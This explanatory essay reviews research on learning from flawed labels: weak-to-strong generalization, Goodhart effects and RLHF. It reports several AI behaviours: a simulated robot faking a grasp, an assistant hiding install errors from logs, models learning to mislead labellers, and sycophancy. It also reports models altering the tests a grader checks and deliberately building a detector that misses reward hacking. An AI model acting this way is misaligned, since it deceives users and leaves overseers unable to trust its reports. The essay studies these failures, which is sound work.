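Friedl and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that if the labeller makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest. A system is robustly capable if it chooses the best available answers, as measured by its training utility, under every relevant set of conditions. That utility depends on matching the labeller's verdict. Where the probable verdict differs from the probable truth, the best answer is therefore the verdict, and a capable enough system knows that this isn't the truth. Friedl and colleagues call such a system an evaluation simulator, a more general version of what the ELK literature calls a human simulator.

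Much of this conclusion follows from the definitions, because if success means agreeing with the labeller, a perfectly successful system will agree with her even when she is wrong. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a builder can't expect a more capable learner to correct the labeller's mistakes while the utility stays the same. A real system that falls short of the best possible score may keep some honest answers, as the experiments with strong students suggest. The proof covers only how the system answers under training conditions, so it doesn't show that the system would agree with the labeller about entirely new kinds of object.

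Theorem 5.2 covers the case where every label is correct. Suppose the labeller is always right in training but would be wrong in some other conditions, such as when code has bugs too subtle for her to notice. In training, giving the true answer and giving her answer always earn the same utility. A training method that is indifferent between systems that do equally well in training may therefore return a system that does either. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no such method can guarantee an honest system.

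Theorem 5.2 shows only that the bad outcome is possible. It gives no probability, so the outcome could be likely or very rare, and the theorem doesn't apply to a method with some other way of preferring the honest system. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, which appeared years earlier, reaches a similar point informally. Its participants ask what would happen if labellers knew everything. Labelling mistakes would then no longer push training towards the ratings, but it would still be undetermined whether the system came to want happy people or ratings that indicate happy people.

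Both theorems rest on simplifying assumptions. They assume that the system and its developers share the same list of variables, so the system already has a variable for "strawberry", and that every question is about the value of one variable. They also assume that the labeller has a correct model of the world and is missing only some observations, which Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic. Theorem 5.1 holds for "almost all" environments of the permitted kind, not every one, and it also requires that the system's answer affect nothing except the system's utility. That requirement fits a classifier looking at objects on a pedestal, but not Yudkowsky's later stage, where the system makes the objects or sends a robot to press the button.

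### How much harm a slightly wrong concept does

In *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), a list of reasons why advanced AI could be fatal, Yudkowsky claims that because people make systematic errors when they assign rewards, a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised those rewards would kill them. He argues that the best explanation of people's answers predicts their errors, and therefore correctly predicts higher scores for the cases that produce those errors.

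In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre asks John Wentworth why it would be lethal for a model of human ratings to be wrong in some places, even if value would be lost there. Wentworth grants that a model is good enough if it is approximately right everywhere, and that it can be further off where both the model and people's real preferences give very low scores. But he worries that human ratings are spectacularly wrong in many situations. One of his milder, everyday examples is a day at a theme park, where waiting in line took up 95% of his time but only about 30% of what he remembered, so a rating made afterwards would reflect too little of the waiting.

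Tyre replies that a very large set of varied examples might rule out every harmful concept without singling out one exact concept. With a trillion examples of happy people, a system might still be unsure whether happiness requires a biological body. Tyre wouldn't much mind how it settled that question, but he would object if it counted people who act happy and feel nothing as happy.

Wentworth answers that a system can have a good concept of happiness without aiming at it. He expects a capable system to form a roughly human concept of happiness even without labels. But whenever happiness and high ratings conflict in training, the system gets more reward by pursuing the ratings, so training will push it towards them. This is the downstream-fit argument applied to a system's goals. More examples with the same systematic errors don't solve the problem, since they only provide more evidence for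 the ratings as the target.

Tyre isn't fully convinced. He suggests that early in training, a system has no detailed model of the people rating it and may learn simpler aims, such as not hurting anyone, some of which might survive. He acknowledges that this requires the system to generalise enough to get from "don't stab people" and "don't shoot people" to "don't harm people", but not as far as "do whatever gets a good rating". Wentworth thinks that a generally intelligent system will rely mostly on explicit concepts and planning, and less on habits left over from earlier training. Tyre offers GPT-4 as a possible counterexample, since it seemed fairly general to him but may be closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb. Neither has evidence that settles the question.

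A commenter on the dialogue uses a mathematical argument to dispute the step from a flawed measure to disaster. Suppose the rating is U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error. If V and X are independent and extreme values are more common for V than for X, then choosing the options with the highest U still yields very high V. Another commenter objects that X is by definition the difference between the rating and the true value, so X and V will often be related. With plastic strawberries, for example, the error is large exactly when the object has no value as fruit. The first commenter agrees that independence is a very strong assumption but thinks that weaker ones may still give useful results.

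The argument that the observer-dependent concept can fit the labels better has much stronger support than the claim about lethality. It requires only systematic errors in the labels and a learner with enough information and capacity to predict them. Concluding that catastrophe would follow also requires assuming that the system pursues ratings as a goal, has great power to affect the world, and can get high ratings in disastrous situations. Wentworth notes that Yudkowsky's claim is conditional. It describes what happens if a system optimises hard for human ratings, and leaves open whether training on labelled examples would produce such a system.

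If a classifier only sorts objects that people bring it, the harm from learning the observer-dependent concept depends on how often convincing fakes turn up and how serious each mistake is. At a customs office looking for counterfeit goods, the concept could fail on most of the counterfeits, because people make them to fool inspectors.

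## Which concept training picks when both fit the labels

If the builders train a classifier only on supermarket strawberries and things that plainly aren't strawberries, both concepts match every label. Which one the classifier learns then depends on the training method's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to favour one concept over the other. Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 rules out a guarantee only for training methods that favour neither concept, so a method with the right bias might still produce the intended one.

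### Simplicity and salience

One plausible bias is towards the simpler concept, but which concept is simpler depends on what the learner can already express. Modern systems first go through a long stage called pretraining, learning from large amounts of text or images before they see the builders' labels. Suppose a model comes out of pretraining with an internal feature that is active whenever a picture contains a strawberry. It could then learn "strawberry" from the labels just by connecting that feature to its answer, while learning the observer-dependent concept would also require a way to recognise the replicas that she would accept.

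The observer-dependent concept can also be the simpler of the two for a model to learn. A model trained on photographs with captions written by people has learned to predict what people call things. It may already have a feature for "people would say strawberry" but none that separates the fruit from a good replica.

A model may also have features for both concepts, one more prominent, or salient, than the other. Training that makes small adjustments will probably pick up the more salient feature first. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests that bringing out a salient concept should require only small changes to the model, but lists a good definition of salience as an open problem.

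### Wentworth's argument from natural abstractions

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth gives a reason to expect pretrained models to have features for ordinary things such as trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would have no such feature. It would contain all the information about the trees, but nothing in it would mark which molecules make up a tree. Somebody would still have to specify where the trees are in the model, which Wentworth calls specifying the embedding. In real neural networks trained for prediction, the embedding of "tree" is often simple, and may be a single neuron or a direction in the activity of a few neurons.

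Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction. The exact position of a molecule in a tree doesn't make a predictable difference to anything far away, because noise in between wipes out the signal. A much smaller amount of information about the tree does help predict distant things. A concept is a natural abstraction if it summarises that information and the summary stays much the same whichever distant things one considers. A network can't keep track of every molecule, so it predicts better using such summaries, and networks with different designs should arrive at similar ones.

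"Strawberry" does well by this standard because knowing that an object is a strawberry helps predict how it smells, when it will rot and what will grow from its seeds. The labeller's verdict on that object predicts little except the label. A learner that starts with a feature for strawberries, but none for the labeller's verdict, can score well by using the strawberry feature.

Wentworth is mainly interested in human values, a harder case than trees or strawberries. He hopes that a system trained on flawed data about what people want would use its existing model of human values to predict the data. But he says it might instead model the process that produced the data, which predicts the data better than human values do. The data therefore have to be good enough to show the system that human values are a useful predictor, but noisy enough that it can't work out how people collected the data.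 Wentworth says there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions. He expects that with most objectives, even a little data would be enough to distinguish human values from the process that produced the data.

In the earlier 10,000-item example, the window ends once there are enough labels that a model of the labeller saves more bits than are needed to describe it.

In 2020, he personally estimated the chance of a simple embedding of human values at about 70%, and the chance that the rest of the plan would then work at 10–20%. That gives roughly 10% overall in the short term, and he guessed half that in the long term. His main worry is that if builders can try several objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well, they will select for systems that look right to them, which would put them in the same position as the woman at the button.

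### How the choice can change during training

While a learner understands fruit but not yet people, as in the case Yudkowsky described, the intended concept is the best one it has, and training will strengthen it. Once the learner can also model the labeller, the effect of further training depends on which errors remain. If the training set contains no fakes, a classifier using the intended concept already gets every label right, so the labels don't push it towards a different concept. If the labeller accepted a few replicas, the classifier still gets those items "wrong", and further training pushes it towards whatever predicts their labels.

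The order of learning protects the intended concept less when builders start again with a better pretrained model, because that model may have learned about both fruit and people before training on the first label. The natural-abstraction argument doesn't clearly help here, since representing what people believe helps a model predict human writing.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

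The most extensive experiments on this choice use one model to label data for another. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels, and use it to label new examples.
2. Train a larger pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
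3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do on the task.

If the student copies the teacher perfectly, it will be exactly as accurate as the teacher. If it learns the task that the teacher was imperfectly doing, it may reach the ceiling. The researchers measure where it ends up by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

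PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

In one of their smaller experiments, the teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that labelled 56.6% of the ImageNet test photographs correctly. The student was a classifier built on a network that had learned from images without any labels. It reached 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on ImageNet's own labels. It therefore gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points over its teacher, a PGR of about 58%. A second, stronger student was more accurate when trained on AlexNet's labels, at 64.2%, but its PGR was only 41.5% because it could reach 74.9% with ImageNet's own labels.

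"Correct" in this experiment means matching ImageNet's labels, including the wrong ones.

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of up to ten million. On 22 sets of language questions, PGR was usually above 20% and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was near zero with the smallest teachers and above 40% when teacher and student were close in size. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, it was about 10% and almost never above 20%.

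### Testing whether students copy mistakes

A student that imitates its teacher perfectly, flaws included, gets a PGR of 0, as the research organisation EleutherAI notes. But a low PGR doesn't prove copying, since a student could make just as many mistakes on different questions. Burns and colleagues therefore also measured how often student and teacher gave the same answer.

If a teacher answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a perfect student would agree with it on exactly those 70%. A student that agrees with this teacher on 80% must be giving the same wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions. Across all three kinds of task in the experiments, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the teacher's accuracy, so the students were copying some mistakes, although larger students copied fewer.

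Accuracy during training gave further evidence. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. It had not yet seen any example twice, so it was getting better at predicting the teacher rather than memorising individual examples. To measure how much accuracy this lost, the researchers used correct labels to stop training at the best moment, which a builder without correct labels couldn't do. Compared with training to the end, this raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the ChatGPT data and 15 on the language questions.

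One remedy was to let the student partly trust its own answers. During training, the target for each example became

(1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own yes-or-no answer,

with α rising to 0.75 for the largest students. If the teacher says yes (1) and the student leans towards no (0), the target is 0.25, so training pushes the student further towards no. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students copied fewer mistakes, and in a few cases they agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels they had trained on. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small. It also assumes that what the student already leans towards is the truth. If its most salient feature is what people would say, the same method could make it more confident in that.

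Two further experiments support the idea that salience matters. The first used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. A probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on a selection of language tasks, compared with 82% for retraining the whole model on correct labels. When the researchers first retrained the model on the weak teacher's labels, a probe trained on correct labels reached 78%. Retraining on flawed labels had made the right answer easier to read from the model's activations, even though the model's own outputs were less accurate than the probe's. In the second experiment, the researchers trained students to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without data on which answers people preferred, before training them on the teacher's labels. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

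Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a mathematical account of how flawed labels can bring out an existing feature. Their student is a small neural network whose pretraining has already narrowed each task down to a set of possible features, so the teacher's labels only need to pick out one of them. The number of examples required depends on the size of that set rather than the size of the full input. Training also leaves the features for other tasks mostly intact if the student devotes enough neurons to them. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, similarly treat the teacher's labels as a way to transfer a concept that the student already has in latent form. But Awano and Suzuki assume that the teacher has learned almost exactly the right feature, so their result doesn't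 cover a student that has to choose between the right feature and one that reproduces the teacher's mistakes.

### Which mistakes a student inherits

A student can only copy mistakes that it can represent. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, connected the student's improvement to its failure to fit the teacher's labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, use this idea to compare teachers. In the simplest version of their model, the teacher's squared error has two parts, one that the student can represent and one that it can't:

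teacher's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + A,

where A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. The student beats its teacher only if the filtered part is larger than A.

Two equally accurate teachers can therefore produce very different students. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the teacher's error is 5 in both cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers fit if the teacher's error has parts of size 4 and 1, A is 2, and the student's error is A plus whichever part it inherits. Li and Cai also prove that a builder can't always determine which case applies from unlabelled data, even an unlimited amount, though a few correct labels are enough. This result is discouraging for the strawberry example. A more capable system can represent more things, which lowers A, but those things may include the difference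 between replicas with a visible seam and replicas without one.

How long a student trains also affects whether it inherits a mistake it can represent. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied a simple image task in which an item can contain an easy signal, a hard signal or both. In a picture of a dog, the face might be the easy signal and the tail the hard one. The student can learn both signals, but the teacher can't learn the hard one, so it guesses when the easy one is missing. When a picture shows both face and tail, the teacher labels it correctly because of the face, and the student can learn from that label that tails also indicate dogs. The student can then correctly label pictures that show only a tail, even when the teacher gets them wrong.

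Oh and colleagues prove that with plenty of data, the student reaches almost perfect accuracy while still disagreeing with some of the teacher's labels. In their experiments, training the student until it matched every label raised its error to near the teacher's. With less data, the student fits all the labels, and whether this does any harm depends on the size of the training set.

More labels can have the same effect as more training. In the linear models of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a student with no advantage over its teacher outperforms it only within a certain range of label counts. Below that range the student learns too little, and above it the student also learns the teacher's errors. Extra labels do no harm to some students with more features than the teacher, because the limited number of features filters out the teacher's errors. The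 paper compares its result with Busbridge and colleagues' 2025 study of language models, in which adding labels from the teacher eventually removed the student's advantage.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern in the data

A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that has nothing to do with the intended concept. In the Waterbirds photo dataset, for example, 95% of the birds appear against the background typical of their kind. A teacher trained on these photographs may rely partly on the background, and it will then make systematic errors on birds shown against an atypical background.

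Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, worked out when a student escapes such errors. Let ℓ be the share of uncommon combinations in the teacher's training data, u their share in the data that the teacher labels for the student, and t their share in the test. If teacher and student represent the background in unrelated ways, the spurious correlation adds an error proportional to

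(t − ℓ)² for the teacher and (u − ℓ)² for the student.

When u equals ℓ, the student's term is zero, and with enough labels the student always does better than the teacher. But when ℓ = 0.4, u = 0.1 and the test is balanced (t = 0.5), the teacher's term is 0.01 and the student's is 0.09. The student still filters out some random noise, but if the background has a strong enough effect, the student does worse than the teacher however many labels it gets.

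Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with pretrained image models on four datasets. Giving the student more uncommon combinations helped when the teacher had learned from balanced data. But if the teacher had learned from the original, unbalanced data, students improved on the teacher most when their own data was just as unbalanced, and the improvement shrank as uncommon combinations approached half of the student's data. This is probably because the teacher makes many of its mistakes on these combinations, so the balanced set contains more wrong labels. Builders who collect extra plastic strawberries and send them to the same labeller may also get more wrong labels.

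Accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons when each student was retrained on the examples it was most confident about, using a training rule that gives less weight to labels the student strongly disagrees with. The average gain was about 4% to 12%, depending on the dataset. When the teacher was biased and the student's data balanced, however, part of the benefit came from removing uncommon combinations from the student's training data. This leaves the student fewer mistakes to copy, but also fewer examples from which it could learn how the intended concept differs from the teacher's.

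### Do small models make human mistakes?

In these experiments the teacher is usually less capable than the student but receives the same input. A labeller fooled by a plastic strawberry, by contrast, may be able to tell plastic from fruit and only lack a closer look. Burns and colleagues warn in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that students that learned from human text may also copy human errors more readily. Their results may also look too good because the students had probably seen questions like the test questions, with human answers, during pretraining. The AlexNet experiment avoids this last problem because its students had never seen labels.

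The same paper compares human difficulty ratings with a small model's confidence and with GPT-4's judgement of which of two questions is easier, to see whether people and models find the same things hard. The three agreed fairly well on mathematics problems but not on some language tasks. For example, GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, though the extra context may make them easier for a small model.

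People are also often reliable on easy items and unreliable on hard ones, so leaving out the hard items avoids wrong labels. The researchers tried this by training models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse.

Burns and colleagues suggest using people as the teachers, such as children in third grade. Such an experiment would need correct answers that don't come from the same kind of judgement. In their ChatGPT experiment, they instead counted human preferences between answers as correct, so a student with a PGR of 100% would predict those preferences as well as the larger model can, including any preference for an answer that only looked better.

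## What happens when a system searches for things labellers accept

A classifier that shares a few of its labeller's mistakes can still be useful for sorting fruit, but it becomes much less reliable when another system searches for objects it will accept.

In the earlier training set of 10,000 objects, the labeller accepted 5,000 strawberries and 180 replicas, so about 3.5% of the accepted objects were fakes. Suppose a classifier has learned to reproduce her verdicts exactly, and the builders connect it to a machine that produces objects and keeps whatever the classifier accepts. If the machine makes ten convincing fakes for every strawberry, about 91% of the objects it keeps are fake. The classifier hasn't changed and would still give the same verdict on every object in the training set.

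If the supply contains k convincing fakes for each strawberry, the share of fakes among the accepted objects is

k / (1 + k).

In training, k was 180/5,000, or 0.036. Its value depends on where the objects come from, so builders can't predict its future value by testing the classifier on the old supply. A real strawberry takes weeks to grow, while a mould can produce plastic ones all day. A machine rewarded only for acceptance gains nothing by using the slower method. In a strawberry field with no plastic within reach, the same machine would mostly pick strawberries, and the classifier's flaw would do little harm.

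### Why a harder search finds rarer errors

Fakes can also win when they are rare. Most classifiers give each object a score, and a search can keep the object with the highest one. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is a fake so evenly red and free of bruises that it scores higher than any real strawberry. A search that examines n random candidates and keeps the best then ends up with a fake with probability

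1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Candidates examined | Chance that the winner is a fake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers per line of code, a policy that makes line count a worse guide to productivity. Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for the related point that optimising a proxy U for a true value V "seeks out upward divergence of U from V". The search passes over objects that the classifier underrates and picks those it overrates, so the two kinds of error don't cancel out.

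Random error in the scores has a milder effect. Suppose each object's score is its quality plus an error, and the two are independent and both follow a standard bell curve. If the search picks an object with a score of 3, its quality will on average be 1.5, which is half its score but still well above the overall average of 0.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that builders can't avoid some gap between what they want and what a trained system does. The objective they write down usually only approximates their intention, and training may not produce a system that pursues even that objective. The paper cites mathematical results showing that such a gap can lead to significant failures under strong optimisation, even when the system behaves roughly as intended in many situations. How soon these failures occur in practice depends on how hard the system searches and what it can reach.

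### Errors that a labeller would catch

A search can also find objects that fool the classifier but would not fool a labeller. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that strong optimisation pushes a system towards outputs that were scarce in the training data of whatever scores them. For example, the classifier may give a high score to a red smear because its training data contained no smears like it, though the labeller would reject it at once.

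In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) use three scores to keep these cases apart: whether an output is correct, how a person with limited time judges it, and how the automatic stand-in for that person used in training rates it. They cite a 2017 summarisation system that learned to get high scores on an automatic measure by writing barely readable summaries, a problem that anyone who looked at them would have noticed.

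Wrong outputs that the person also scores highly are more dangerous, because checking samples doesn't reveal them. Builders who regularly check samples and fix the problems they find will remove red smears much faster than plastic strawberries. Wen and colleagues make the same point about developers, who may believe a model has improved when it has only become more convincing.

### The robot hand

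An early case comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which introduced much of today's method for training on human preferences. The paper describes training simulated robots and game-playing programs without giving them a score to aim for. A reward model learned from a person's choices between two short clips of the system's behaviour, and the algorithm selected more comparisons where it was most uncertain. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took the person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

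OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work, also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The labeller was judging a flat image, in which a hand around the object and a hand in front of it can look alike. The robot tried different movements, the labeller preferred clips that looked like a grasp, and training made the movements in those clips more common. This could happen without the robot knowing that anyone was watching.

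The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help labellers judge depth. The lines fixed the problem by giving labellers better evidence, without changing how the system learned from them. But they help only with errors about depth, and somebody had to realise that the robot wasn't holding anything before the researchers could fix it.

### When labellers see only part of what happened

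*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what training produces when labellers see less than the system does. In one example, a chatbot reads web pages before answering, and the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down without seeing those pages.

Let s be everything that happens during a task, and let G(s) be its true return, meaning the total reward it deserves. The labeller sees only an observation O(s). From this she forms a belief B about what may have happened, and she judges by the average return she expects under that belief. The observed return is therefore

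G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′),

where the sum runs over every sequence of events s′ that she considers possible. Lang and colleagues prove that if events fully determine what she sees, then with unlimited comparisons ordinary RLHF learns G_obs, up to a constant. A policy is a system's way of choosing actions. Training will favour the policy with the highest average observed return, J_obs, even if another policy has a higher average true return, J.

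In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the labeller sees only a log. The assistant can skip a difficult package, install it normally, or install it in a way that keeps error messages out of the log. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 4 points, skipping the package 0, a failure with a visible error −2, and a failure without one −3, because the user won't know that something is broken. The log shows no message about the package if the assistant skips it or hides a failure. When the labeller sees no message, she thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so she values the outcome at 0.2 × (−3), or −0.6.

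| What the assistant does | Average true return | Average observed return |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the package | 0 | −0.6 |
| Installs it and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs it and hides errors | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The second policy is the best, but training on her feedback selects the third. Her feedback would favour showing errors only if she thought a silent log meant a hidden failure more than two-thirds of the time. Her 20% estimate might be sensible for ordinary assistants, but once training has favoured hiding errors, a silent log always means a failure. Lang and colleagues note that the gap would disappear if the labeller knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, which they call unrealistic. Feedback from a user who later tried to run the software would also expose the failure.

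Lang and colleagues call this kind of failure deceptive inflation. To define it, they split the labeller's error into two parts:

overestimation E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it raises both the average overestimation and the average observed return. The definition doesn't require the system to intend to deceive. Hiding errors instead of showing them raises the average overestimation from 0 to 1.2 points and the observed return from 1 to 1.7.

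They call the other failure overjustification. It occurs when a policy lowers the average underestimation but also the true return. In their example, a PhD student meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the meeting to discuss what to do next. If the student instead spends the whole hour on the past week, the adviser gets a more accurate picture of the work, but the two have no time left to plan.

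The main theorem says that if a policy is best by observed return but not by true return, it must show at least one of these failures compared with any policy that is best by true return but not by observed return. The proof is short. For any policy, averaging the errors gives

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻.

The policy that training selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the left-hand side is larger for it. The right-hand side must be larger too, which means that average overestimation has gone up or average underestimation has gone down. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a bound: a worse policy can look best only if the labeller's average error shifts in its favour by at least as much as it loses in true return. The assistant that hides errors loses 0.5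 points of true return and gains 1.2 points from labeller error.

Lang and colleagues also trained systems on feedback from a simulated labeller in two small installation tasks. In one, the system's behaviour changed at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. In the other, its behaviour matched the prediction in all but four cases.

The theory assumes that labellers choose sensibly given what they believe, apart from some randomness, and Lang and colleagues expect real labellers to do no better. It also leaves out direct messages from the system to the labeller, such as a reassuring summary of its own work. The theorem doesn't estimate how much true return the selected policy loses, and an optimal policy can also sometimes look better than it is. But the theorem does show that training on partial observations can reward a policy for looking better while doing worse work. Whether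 a good model of the labeller's beliefs could fix this is a separate question.

### Three minutes to check an answer

In a study with people, Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a language model better at convincing its labellers without making it more correct.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

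The researchers trained question-answering models with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in this kind of task, and the other on the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and dated from 2023 and 2024.

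Thirty-five native English speakers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, judged the answers to the questions. All had experience of this kind of reading, and they could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgements. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and didn't tell the labellers whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

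After RLHF, the labellers accepted more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in acceptance (percentage points) | Labellers' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
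| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the labellers ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The last column covers only the problems that both models got wrong, so the increase there happened because the later model's mistakes were more convincing, not because it made more of them. In the strawberry example, this is like the machine improving its replicas and the labeller accepting a larger share of them.

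Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of labellers made more errors on the later model's outputs, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, because people used the full three minutes for both question-answering models and spent slightly longer on the later model's programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and people accepted wrong outputs far less often. This suggests the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

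### A rerun with the whole story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll then found serious problems in the question-answering part of the experiment, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without any of the story. In the reruns of the original set-up, the trained models chose the same letter for about 98% of the questions.

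A model in this position usually can't work out the right answer, and its reward model can't identify one. Its builders wanted correct answers, but almost the only thing the model can improve is how good its argument sounds.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had that model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model hardly did better than chance, so most of the gain came from having the full text.

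Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that reward hacking disappeared even with the shortened stories. They define reward hacking as training reward going up while accuracy goes down. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance doesn't meet that definition, but it could still be learning to convince people without becoming more correct, which is what worried Wen and colleagues. The rerun can't show whether this happened, because they didn't repeat the study with human labellers. They also reran only one of the three settings.

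A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team, who say that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that companies with less computing power may face the same problem. The team left the story out of the task-specific reward model's input on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. The critics answer that the original paper never mentioned these choices and presented its set-up as ordinary practice.

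The finding that labellers accepted more wrong answers from these models still holds, including for labellers who had the whole passage. But the question-answering results are much weaker evidence that well-run RLHF produces such models. The programming result is less affected. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if those faults explained most of the effect.

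The rerun also shows why the ratio of fakes to strawberries matters so much. When the model had the full story, it could answer correctly and training made it more accurate, but without the story it mostly couldn't answer correctly. Builders can therefore reduce the problem by making good work easier to produce, as well as by making labellers less likely to accept fakes. This is difficult on tasks where the system doesn't know how to do good work and the labeller can't recognise it.

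### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a user writes that she thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks the model to confirm it. If people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, their ratings contain a systematic error. The model can predict this error because the user's opinion is in the prompt, so it can give a wrong answer that she is likely to accept as correct.

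Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, sycophantic or long. They also cite Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. Wang and colleagues group sycophancy with excessive length and politeness as examples of the most common form of reward hacking, in which a model exaggerates surface features that correlate with high ratings. These features are easier to produce than better reasoning, so the model learns them first.

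The effect of training on ratings may depend on who gives them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who doubt the experiment by Wen and colleagues, accept that training on human feedback has led to misleading behaviour in systems that companies have released. They attribute it to feedback from users, which they say differs importantly from feedback from hired labellers. A hired labeller can receive instructions and a bonus for being right, as in the experiment. A user who asks about her own opinion or plans has a stake in the answer, and usually nobody checks whether the answer she approves is correct. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Williams and colleagues as evidence of models manipulating particular users.

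### Reward hacking without human labellers

Replacing the human labeller with a program changes which fakes succeed. The process that scores a model's outputs in training or testing is called the grader, and by 2026 it is often another language model or an automatic check. A grader model has its own blind spots, which the model in training can learn to exploit. Wang and colleagues point out that automatic checks, such as comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, typically ignore how the model reached its answer, so a valid derivation and a made-up one can get the same score. This may not matter if the builders want only the answer, but it does if they want reasoning they can rely on.

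Wang and colleagues also describe models that get a high score by changing the tests or logs that the grader relies on. This is a modern version of the robot that ran over and pressed the button. Making the grader more observant doesn't help if the model can alter what the grader observes. The survey suggests that models which learn small shortcuts may go on to treat satisfying the grader as a task of its own. Li and colleagues cite a case reported by MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2025, in which a model asked to build a detector for reward hacking deliberately designed one that would look credible but miss subtle cases.

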